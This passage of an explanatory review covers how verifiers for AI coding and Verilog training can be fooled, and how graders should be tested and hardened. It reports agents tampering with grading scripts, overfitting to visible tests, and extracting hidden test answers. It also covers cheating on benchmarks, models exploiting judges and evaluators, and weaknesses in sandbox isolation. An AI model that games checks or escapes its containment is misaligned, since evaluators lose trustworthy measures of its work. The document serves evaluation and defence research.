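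Gupta and Joshi describe controlled experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept any wrong answer that contained a chosen word or phrase. With one such word, the model ended up with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. With a phrase, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a word or phrase worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it. The damage depended on how often the model already used the word or phrase and how much it gained by doing so.

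Models can also work around false rejects. In the same experiments, a checker rejected correct answers in English, so the model learned to answer in Chinese.

### The Qwen team's rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* gives three criteria for a training reward. The reward should be scalable, meaning practical to compute for very many attempts; faithful, meaning that it reflects what the user wants; and robust, meaning that it stays faithful as the model gets better at finding the reward's weaknesses. According to the Qwen team, tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what users want. Language models as judges are scalable and can be faithful, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

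The team took its tasks from merged pull requests, as in SWE-bench. To remove tasks with misleading tests, it built a judge that explores the project, runs commands and assesses whether the instruction is clear enough to solve the task and whether the tests check what the instruction asks for.

The judge agreed with human labels better on clarity than on whether the tests matched the instruction. Given examples and the reference solution, it scored 91 out of 100 for clarity and 81 for the match, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

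Good tests still don't show how an agent arrived at its patch. The team had already deleted later changes from each project's history, because these might contain the fix, and had cut off network access where a task didn't need it. It then reviewed what agents did on the training tasks, where 60.0% of attempts passed:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
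| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix from outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that retrieved a solution passed more often than average. Those that tampered with the scripts passed less often, possibly because agents resort to tampering when they are stuck, so this doesn't show that tampering is useless.

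The team therefore added a monitor to the training. It checks the commands, network access and files in each attempt for known suspicious patterns, and the training program lowers the reward when the monitor finds one. Periodically, another agent reviews recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the list of patterns.

The next table compares training with and without the monitor. A pass is "hacked" if the monitor flags it and "clean" if it doesn't.

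| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The last column is the sum of the other two. Someone who looked only at the tests would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse on all three benchmarks. During training without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while clean passes fell sharply towards the end.

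The monitor used in training was also used to determine which passes were clean. A model trained to avoid the patterns it flags might have found shortcuts that the monitor misses, and these would count as clean. The periodic reviews reduce this risk, but the Qwen team used its own monitor to evaluate its own models, so an outside check would be valuable. Weak tests can also let a wrong patch count as a clean pass, and a flagged patch can be correct if the agent copied the real fix.

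The team tried other rewards for work that is hard to evaluate with tests. For web pages, a judge that saw only screenshots and source code gave higher scores to longer code, so the model learned to write longer code. A judge that had a program click through the page in a browser avoided this problem. When the team fine-tuned a model on outputs chosen by the second judge, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

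Users' replies can serve as verdicts too. A language model labelled each reply in 535,737 exchanges between the company's engineers and a coding assistant as approving, neutral or disapproving. Excluding opening requests, only 3.5% were approving, probably because satisfied users move on to the next request, while 20.0% were disapproving. A model trained to favour approved work and avoid disapproved work solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training that ignored the labels.

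The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the verifier during training. Its experiments support this for tests and for judges that only read code, but they cover only a few models from one developer and can't show that it holds for every verifier.

### Rewards for hardware designs

*QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, whose testbench appeared in the first section, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write Verilog. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* computes the reward by simulating each new design beside a reference:

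1. A program finds the reference design's inputs, outputs, clock and reset signals.
2. For a circuit without registers, the simulator runs 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs. For a typical circuit with registers, it runs 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles with an ordinary reset at the start, and another 100 with resets at random times.
3. The design earns 1 if its outputs always match the reference and the model's answer has the required format. Otherwise it earns 0.

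The researchers first needed written requests to go with their reference designs. One language model described about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from GitHub, and another, DeepSeek-R1, wrote new code from the descriptions. If the new code matched the original in simulation, the description had probably kept the necessary information. The researchers trained their model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, then used about 3,100 of the harder tasks where the code had matched for reinforcement learning.

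These are the success rates for a single attempt, in percent:

| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v1.1 | 57.4 | 72.9 | 64.8 |
| RTLLM v2 | 57.2 | 68.0 | 64.7 |
| VerilogEval v2, from a specification | 65.2 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| VerilogEval v1, machine-written tasks | 76.2 | 76.5 | 81.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the small model outperformed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on RTLLM but not on VerilogEval. Simulation may also overstate the gain in correct designs, since testbench-trained models in *VeriInteresting* lost most of their lead under equivalence checking.

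Random inputs can miss rare faults, so some wrong designs still earn the reward. Wrong designs can also be accepted when a test ends without a verdict. *iCoder-27B* (2026) reports that its system had counted a simulation as a success if it printed no failure message, so designs whose simulations stopped early earned the full reward. The revised system gives a reward of 1 only when the testbench explicitly reports success. If the tools break down twice, it records −1 to mark the verdict as missing.

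Later systems also reward designs for being small, fast or low in power use. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) adds these goals to existing models, including the version of CodeV-R1 trained only by imitation. *AutoC2V* (2026) gives zero reward to designs that fail a functional check and uses a trained model to predict the quality of the rest, because running the real synthesis tools on every attempt would take too much computation. Errors in those predictions are another weakness that an agent could learn to exploit.

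In *Alpha-RTL* (2026), a design must match its reference on about 1,050 inputs before the system measures its speed, power and area. One of the circuits takes two 24-bit numbers and a one-bit mode signal, so it has 2^49 possible inputs. A design could save area by leaving out logic that the 1,050 inputs never need, and the search for smaller circuits would favour it. Requiring a proof that the winning design is equivalent to its reference would catch this.

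Other researchers give partial credit, so that a model can learn from attempts that aren't fully correct. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) compares a module's individual signals with the reference and uses the correct ones for training, even if others are wrong. *RTLSeek* (2026) has the model write a set of designs. It adds one point if any of them is valid Verilog and another if any passes a testbench, plus points for variety and context. A set of ten designs therefore earns the full testbench point even if nine of them fail.

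*Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026) uses equivalence checking to reward assertions. Suppose the reference requires an answer within eight cycles:

| Generated assertion | Relation to the reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Within 8 cycles | Equivalent | 1.0 |
| Within 12 cycles | Weaker | 0.6 |
| Within 4 cycles | Stronger | 0.4 |
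| Valid code that the checker can't handle | Unknown | 0.15 |
| Anything else | Wrong or invalid | 0 |

An assertion that is always true is weaker than any requirement, so it would score 0.6 under these rules alone. A model that wrote exact assertions half the time and scored 0 the rest of the time would average 0.5. Training could therefore favour assertions that are always true, unless another check excludes them.

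Ghorab and colleagues scored models by the share of logic pieces that matched. For whole designs, this share could also serve as partial credit in training, but they did not use it that way.

### How much harm have wrong rewards done?

Wrong fixes have ended up in real training data. The 873 patches that Rajan examined came from a set of 5,016 recorded attempts. Other researchers had fine-tuned the agent model SWE-agent-LM-32B on this set, keeping only attempts that passed the tests. A model judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) to be wrong. One of these handles only the exact case that the test checks, and another removes two security checks from a login service. Rajan chose patches whose text differed from the reference fix, so the share of wrong fixes in the whole set is probably slightly lower.

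The same kind of review found smaller shares of wrong patches in two other public training sets: 26 of 485 in R2E-Gym (5.4%) and 9 of 384 in Open-SWE-Traces (2.3%). For two of those nine, the tests checked only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue still passed.

These counts don't show whether the wrong fixes made any model worse. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without those fixes.

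Zhang did a similar experiment on the short Python problems in MBPP, and preregistered it by fixing the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from about 105 generated tests per problem. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and scored both versions on 292 other problems, using the larger kind of test suite.

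The model trained on the larger suites did better by 0.20 percentage points. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Two models from other families also stayed within the 1.5-point limit. During training, however, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, so the weak tests made progress look better than it was.

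Part of that extra reward went to acceptable programs, because the generated tests had faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the generated tests and judged about 48% to be actually wrong (confidence interval 36% to 61%).

Wrong programs didn't become more common during training. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before it began, and even the 55 programs with the most frequent error were all different, so the models hadn't learned a repeatable shortcut.

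When correct and wrong programs in a group both passed, training reinforced them equally. But in about 12% of the groups with any pass, every passing program had failed the generated tests, so all the reinforcement went to programs that were often wrong. The loss was larger, at 1.6 points, on the 47 held-out problems with the weakest tests. Zhang found this only after looking at the data, and it didn't clearly recur with the other two models.

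Zhang's result is consistent with the Qwen team's because a small model writing one short function can't look up a fix or alter the grading scripts, while Qwen's agents could try such shortcuts and reuse them on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi likewise find across their review that verifier errors a model can learn to trigger often halt or reverse its progress, while other errors usually slow it or do limited damage. In an extreme case, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator exploited this in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

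Little direct evidence shows how weak tests affect larger agents. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three training sets and reports better results. Showing how much of the improvement came from the tests would require a comparison like Zhang's, with a capable agent working on whole projects.

A small amount of reward hacking in the training data may have a disproportionate effect. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained to imitate recorded attempts, 1.2% of which contained hacking. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Zhang cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learns to hack its rewards on some tasks can become misaligned in other ways on other tasks.

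## How should a grader be tested before it is trusted?

A grader is a program, so it can have bugs like the code it grades. Most of the grading errors described so far were discovered only after benchmark scores had been published or a model had been trained on the verdicts. Developers can find many of these errors earlier by running the grader on submissions whose correct verdicts they already know.

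### Five control runs

| Submission | Right verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No change at all | Fail | The tests don't check the request, or missing results count as passes |
| The reference solution | Pass | A broken environment or a wrong expected value |
| A different valid solution | Pass | Tests or an environment tied to the reference |
| Known wrong solutions | Fail | Weak tests |
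| Any of these, several times | The same every time | Erratic tests, or data left over from an earlier run |

The easiest control to run is an empty submission. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks ask for something the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted doing nothing as refusing.

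Coding benchmarks need this control too. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) started with 653 coding tasks for testing small agents and kept only the 579 that loaded properly and on which the reference patch passed and an empty patch failed.

The empty submission also has to fail for the right reason. If the test machine lacks a library, every submission fails, so the empty submission's failure doesn't show that the tests work. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-programming tasks, therefore requires the starting project to compile and then to fail on the behaviour that the task's builders removed.

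A grader can pass the reference solution and still reject other correct ones, as the Django test for "0-0-0" did. The software installed on the grading machine can also cause this. Graders often run without internet access so that agents can't download the published fix, so someone has to install the necessary packages beforehand. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, rebuilt a grader that stored only the packages the reference solution needed. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but the grader rejected 6 of 15 other patches that had passed the official tests, because those six used packages or versions it didn't have. All six passed once the researchers supplied the missing packages.

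Ding and colleagues chose those tasks because they expected trouble, so 6 in 15 isn't a typical rate. In a broader sample, their only change was to switch off the network, and none of 59 accepted patches failed. With so few patches, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Failed attempts by agents are a good source of alternative solutions. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a practical guide, recommends replaying a failed attempt step by step to find out whether the task was hard or the test unfair. It treats several agents giving the same "wrong" answer as a warning sign. An unfair test has to be loosened, and *ClawArena-Team* (2026) requires a known wrong answer to fail the loosened version.

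Known wrong solutions can be mutants or crude shortcuts. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set up software for customers, keeps a generic stub as a permanent control, so its builders notice if a later change to the grader lets the stub pass.

Repeating a run a few times exposes only very erratic tests. If a test fails at random in one run out of ten, three runs will all pass 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

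A grader can also give the same verdict every time on one machine and a different verdict on another. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own agent and uses SWE-bench tasks to choose the best version. In 23 cases, all six reruns disagreed with the original verdict, but seven of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the containers changed 16 verdicts. The same version still came out best, but it had led by 13 tasks out of about 200, and a smaller lead could have been reversed.

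### A grader that read the wrong database

A grader can change the very thing it is supposed to examine. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault while using τ-bench, where an agent serves a customer by changing records in a database. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order, and the agent says goodbye without doing it:

1. The benchmark's scoring function records a fingerprint of the database, in which the order is still open.
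2. It resets the database and carries out the reference solution, which cancels the order.
3. It compares the two fingerprints, finds a difference and correctly returns a failure.
4. It leaves the database as it is, with the order cancelled.
5. A separate script then examines the database, finds the cancelled order and records a pass.

The script in step 5 was Chen's own. The standard software uses the verdict from step 3, so this fault doesn't affect the benchmark's scores. Each part worked on its own, and the error appeared only when Chen combined them.

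Chen corrected the results by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a clean database. The number of attempts with the right final database fell from 4,194 to 2,883, out of 4,320. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The error affected some agents more than others. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had narrowly led the four agents but dropped to third, 8.8 percentage points behind the new leader.

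The reference solution would have passed with or without this bug, so running it through the grader could not have exposed the problem. Any of three easy checks would have: submitting nothing, scoring the same attempt twice and requiring the same verdict, or confirming that scoring leaves the database unchanged.

Chen combined eight checks of this kind into a suite and tested it by planting faults in the scoring function. The suite caught 54 of the 57 faults that measurably changed the function's behaviour. All three misses were the same fault in different settings, which made the scoring function hide its internal errors. Chen wrote all the faults, so the suite may do worse on unfamiliar ones. The suite couldn't be used on a second benchmark because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state there.

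### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Control runs look for accidental errors, but an agent may also interfere with the grader. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, designed their verifiers on the assumption that the agent's code might be hostile. Their benchmark has 69 tasks, in each of which an agent extends one program through 5 to 15 requests. A separate verifier grades the program after each request:

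| Protection | How the verifiers provide it |
|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Most graded cases are hidden and differ from the practice checks. Speed tests generate new inputs during grading. |
| Clean environment | The verifier copies the agent's files into a separate container and rebuilds the program from source. |
| No access to the grader | The agent's code runs under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. |
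| Failure when tests don't run | The score is zero if the build fails, if fewer cases run than expected or if grading takes too long. |

The design also includes the do-nothing control, because the program from the previous step must fail the new step's tests.

Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked early versions of their verifiers and added a check for each attack that worked. One submission stored the outputs of an encryption function and returned them when the same inputs recurred. This made the function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call.

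Giving zero when tests don't run prevents an agent from passing by breaking them, but it can also fail a correct program because of a machine fault. In Ding and colleagues' study, tests for four tasks ran out of memory even on the control submissions. Wu and colleagues recommend recording timeouts, machine errors and skipped tests separately from wrong behaviour. A grader can avoid both problems by withholding credit, recording the cause, and repeating the run if the machine was at fault.

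The barrier between agent and grader needs its own tests. An audit of FDE-Bench found that processes on the agent's side could reach the connection that controlled the grader's containers. The builders replaced that setup, and live probes now check the isolation. Earlier versions of Nguyen's container system passed all their scripted escape tests but still had nine serious weaknesses between them, mostly in files, disk space and services that the container shared with its host. The seventh and final version passed 200 scripted attacks, and separate reviewers found no serious weakness in it. Both the reviewers and the builders of Nguyen's system were AI agents, so an independent human review would add assurance.

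### Strengthening a grader by attacking it

Few benchmark builders have time to attack every grader by hand. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the attacks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first had three models try to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the graders' code, and the models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%).

The repair process starts by moving the grader into a separate container and copying in only the files that it needs. One model then tries to earn a pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, another model repairs the grader, and the attacks start again on the new version. A repair has to pass three checks:

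- a review confirms that it hasn't weakened the tests or changed the task;
- solutions already known to be valid still pass;
- a model that hasn't seen any solution or the grader's code can still solve the task.

The model used for this, GPT-5.6 Luna, was weaker than the models that later tested the result. Here are the success rates per attempt for one of those testers, Claude Opus 5, on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work:

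| Version of the grader | Honest attempts | Cheating, no help | Cheating, with known exploits | Cheating, with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate container only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Same, without the three checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Hardening reduced unaided cheating from 69.9% to 12.1%, and more than half of that reduction came from the separate container. The honest solve rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. Some honest attempts may also have passed the original graders with wrong answers, since the researchers counted every honest pass without reviewing it.

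Without the checks on repairs, the graders blocked slightly more cheating but rejected many more honest attempts. The checks also caught errors that a fixed set of valid solutions would have missed. In one task, all 11 known solutions passed a repaired grader, but a new valid solution failed because it needed a file that the grader no longer copied.

Opus 5 still cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts when it could read the hardened grader's code. Much of the protection therefore depends on keeping that code secret. The researchers haven't yet used the hardened graders in training, where a model makes many attempts and might discover the remaining weaknesses from its scores alone.

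The results also varied between benchmarks. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, unaided cheating by Opus 5 fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and honest solves fell from 95.3% to 90.3%.

### How to count an attempt that cheats

Even if every case of cheating is detected, someone has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 pass honestly, 30 fail and 30 pass by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 57% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes.

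This choice made a large difference when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In some attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests or found source code that revealed the answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
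|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but publishing all three shows how much the estimate depends on how the attempts are counted. An evaluator who reports only one figure should decide how to count them before seeing the results.

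### What to report with a verdict

"Passed" can mean anything from one successful test to a full review by a maintainer. Wu and colleagues propose a five-part evidence profile for each verdict on a patch:

- **Test provenance and exposure:** who wrote the tests, and what the agent learned about them while it worked. A hidden test still counts as exposed if the agent received its pass or fail result and used that to revise the patch.
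- **Behavioural scope:** which inputs and features the tests covered.
- **Oracle basis and dependence:** where the expected results came from, and whether the same model or the same reading of the request also produced the patch.
- **Execution integrity:** which tests ran, on which software versions, and what happened to skipped tests, errors and timeouts.
- **Label adjudication:** who decided disputed cases, on what grounds, and how many remain undecided.

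The profile has no total score, because strength in one part can't make up for weakness in another.

For PatchDiff's 877 passing patches, the profile separates counts that are easy to merge. The wider developer tests and the generated tests flagged 45 of the same patches, so adding their totals would count those patches twice. Neither set of tests flagged 594 patches, but that doesn't prove those patches are correct. The profile also records the patches that the researchers couldn't decide on as undecided.

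A benchmark can also account for undecided cases by reporting its score as a range. Chen describes an audit by Gao and Zhou that does this. If 60 of 100 attempts pass, 30 fail and 10 are undecided, the score is 60% to 70%.

The profile is a proposal, and Wu and colleagues haven't yet measured whether different people would fill it in the same way or whether it improves decisions. But a careful evaluator already has most of the information needed to fill it in.

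### A grading plan for a bug fix in a library

Suppose a library has a function that converts text such as "1h30m" into seconds. According to the bug report, it loses the excess whenever the minutes or seconds are above 59. For "90m", it returns 1,800 instead of 5,400. The checks below run from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Example of what it would catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild the library in a clean container and run all its existing tests | The patch breaks the function that turns seconds back into text |
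| 2. Run hidden tests: "90m" gives 5,400 and "75s" gives 75 | The patch corrects minutes but not seconds |
| 3. Generate random hours h, minutes m and seconds s, and expect 3,600h + 60m + s | The patch works for 90 minutes but fails above 1,440 |
| 4. Compare with the old version on text with no number above 59, including invalid text | The function now accepts "5x" as five seconds |
| 5. Have a language model look for faults, and run every failing input it proposes | The patch changed a shared helper, and a timer elsewhere now stops early |
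| 6. Ask a maintainer to read the patch | The patch adds a large new dependency to fix one line |

A failure in any of the first three checks is enough to reject the patch, if the existing tests are sound. A difference in check 4 needs a decision, because the old version's handling of invalid text may have been accidental.

Before grading any agent, the developer runs the controls. The unchanged library must fail check 2 by returning 1,800, and an import error there would mean the grader is broken. Two different valid solutions must pass, such as one that adds up the seconds directly and one that first carries extra minutes into hours. A patch that handles only the text "90m" must fail, and so must one that repairs only minutes. Each control runs several times, on at least two machines if possible.

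The plan includes no checks for negative durations, which aren't in the bug report, or for programs outside the library that relied on the old behaviour.

### A grading plan for a FIFO buffer

This example uses a FIFO (first in, first out) buffer, the kind of circuit also used in the simulation section. It holds four 32-bit numbers and uses one clock. Its `ready` output is 1 when it can accept a number, and its `valid` output is 1 when a number is available to read. The specification doesn't define how many clock ticks a number takes to reach the output.

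| Check | Example of what it would catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Compile the design and run a lint tool, which looks for suspicious code | A two-bit counter that the code compares with 4 |
| 2. Simulate fixed sequences: fill the buffer, empty it, then push 7, 7 and 9 | The buffer drops repeated numbers |
| 3. Simulate random pushes, pops and pauses against a Python model, with random values in the registers at power-up | The buffer loses a number when a push and a pop coincide, or the reset misses a register |
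| 4. Prove assertions about order and capacity, with cover checks | The buffer corrupts one particular 32-bit value |
| 5. Convert the design to logic gates and run a timing tool | The circuit is too slow for its clock |
| 6. Ask an engineer to review the design and the specification | The Python model and the assertions share a misreading |

The simulations compare the order of the numbers and ignore exactly when each one appears, so a slightly slower design can pass. To prove the order is right, the tool considers any single push, counts the numbers already waiting, and checks that the pushed number comes out after exactly that many pops. If the proof doesn't finish, the tool can still check a limited number of cycles, and the report should include that number. If there is a trusted buffer, equivalence checking against it could replace some of the assertions, as long as the check allows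 for different delays.

The do-nothing control is a design that holds every output at 0. It never accepts a number, so the simulation has nothing to compare and reports no errors. It also satisfies the rule that a full buffer must not be ready. The grader must therefore also require the buffer to accept four numbers after a reset and later return all four.

Two valid designs should pass. One leaves the numbers in place and keeps track of the oldest, and the other moves every number forward after each pop. The faulty designs from the table must fail. Repeating a simulation with the same random seed must give the same verdict, while changing the seed tests new sequences.

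The six checks don't show whether a four-place buffer is large enough for the blocks that will use it. The plan also leaves out delays that depend on the final chip layout, and the design isn't suitable for connecting two parts of a chip that run on separate clocks.

### The two completed reports

Suppose both submissions pass every automatic check. The five-part records could then look like this:

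| Part | Bug fix | FIFO buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and exposure | A developer wrote the hidden tests from the bug report. The agent saw only the library's existing tests. | An engineer wrote the tests from the specification. The agent saw two sample sequences and no grading results. |
| Scope | Durations up to 10,000 hours, and invalid text with numbers up to 59. No negative durations. | Order and capacity proven for every input sequence after a reset. One clock, with timing estimated before layout. |
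| Oracle | The bug report, the formula and the old version | A Python model and assertions, both by the same engineer |
| Execution | All tests ran, none were skipped, and the controls agreed on two machines. | All proofs finished, and the cover checks reached both a full and an empty buffer. The report lists tool versions and random seeds. |
| Adjudication | Three differences from the old version: a maintainer accepted two, and one is undecided. | A second engineer compared the assertions with the specification and found no disagreement. |

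The old version rejected text with a space in it, "1h 30m", and the version with the bug fix accepts it. Which behavior is correct is still undecided, and the maintainer can settle it by adding a sentence to the documentation and a matching test.
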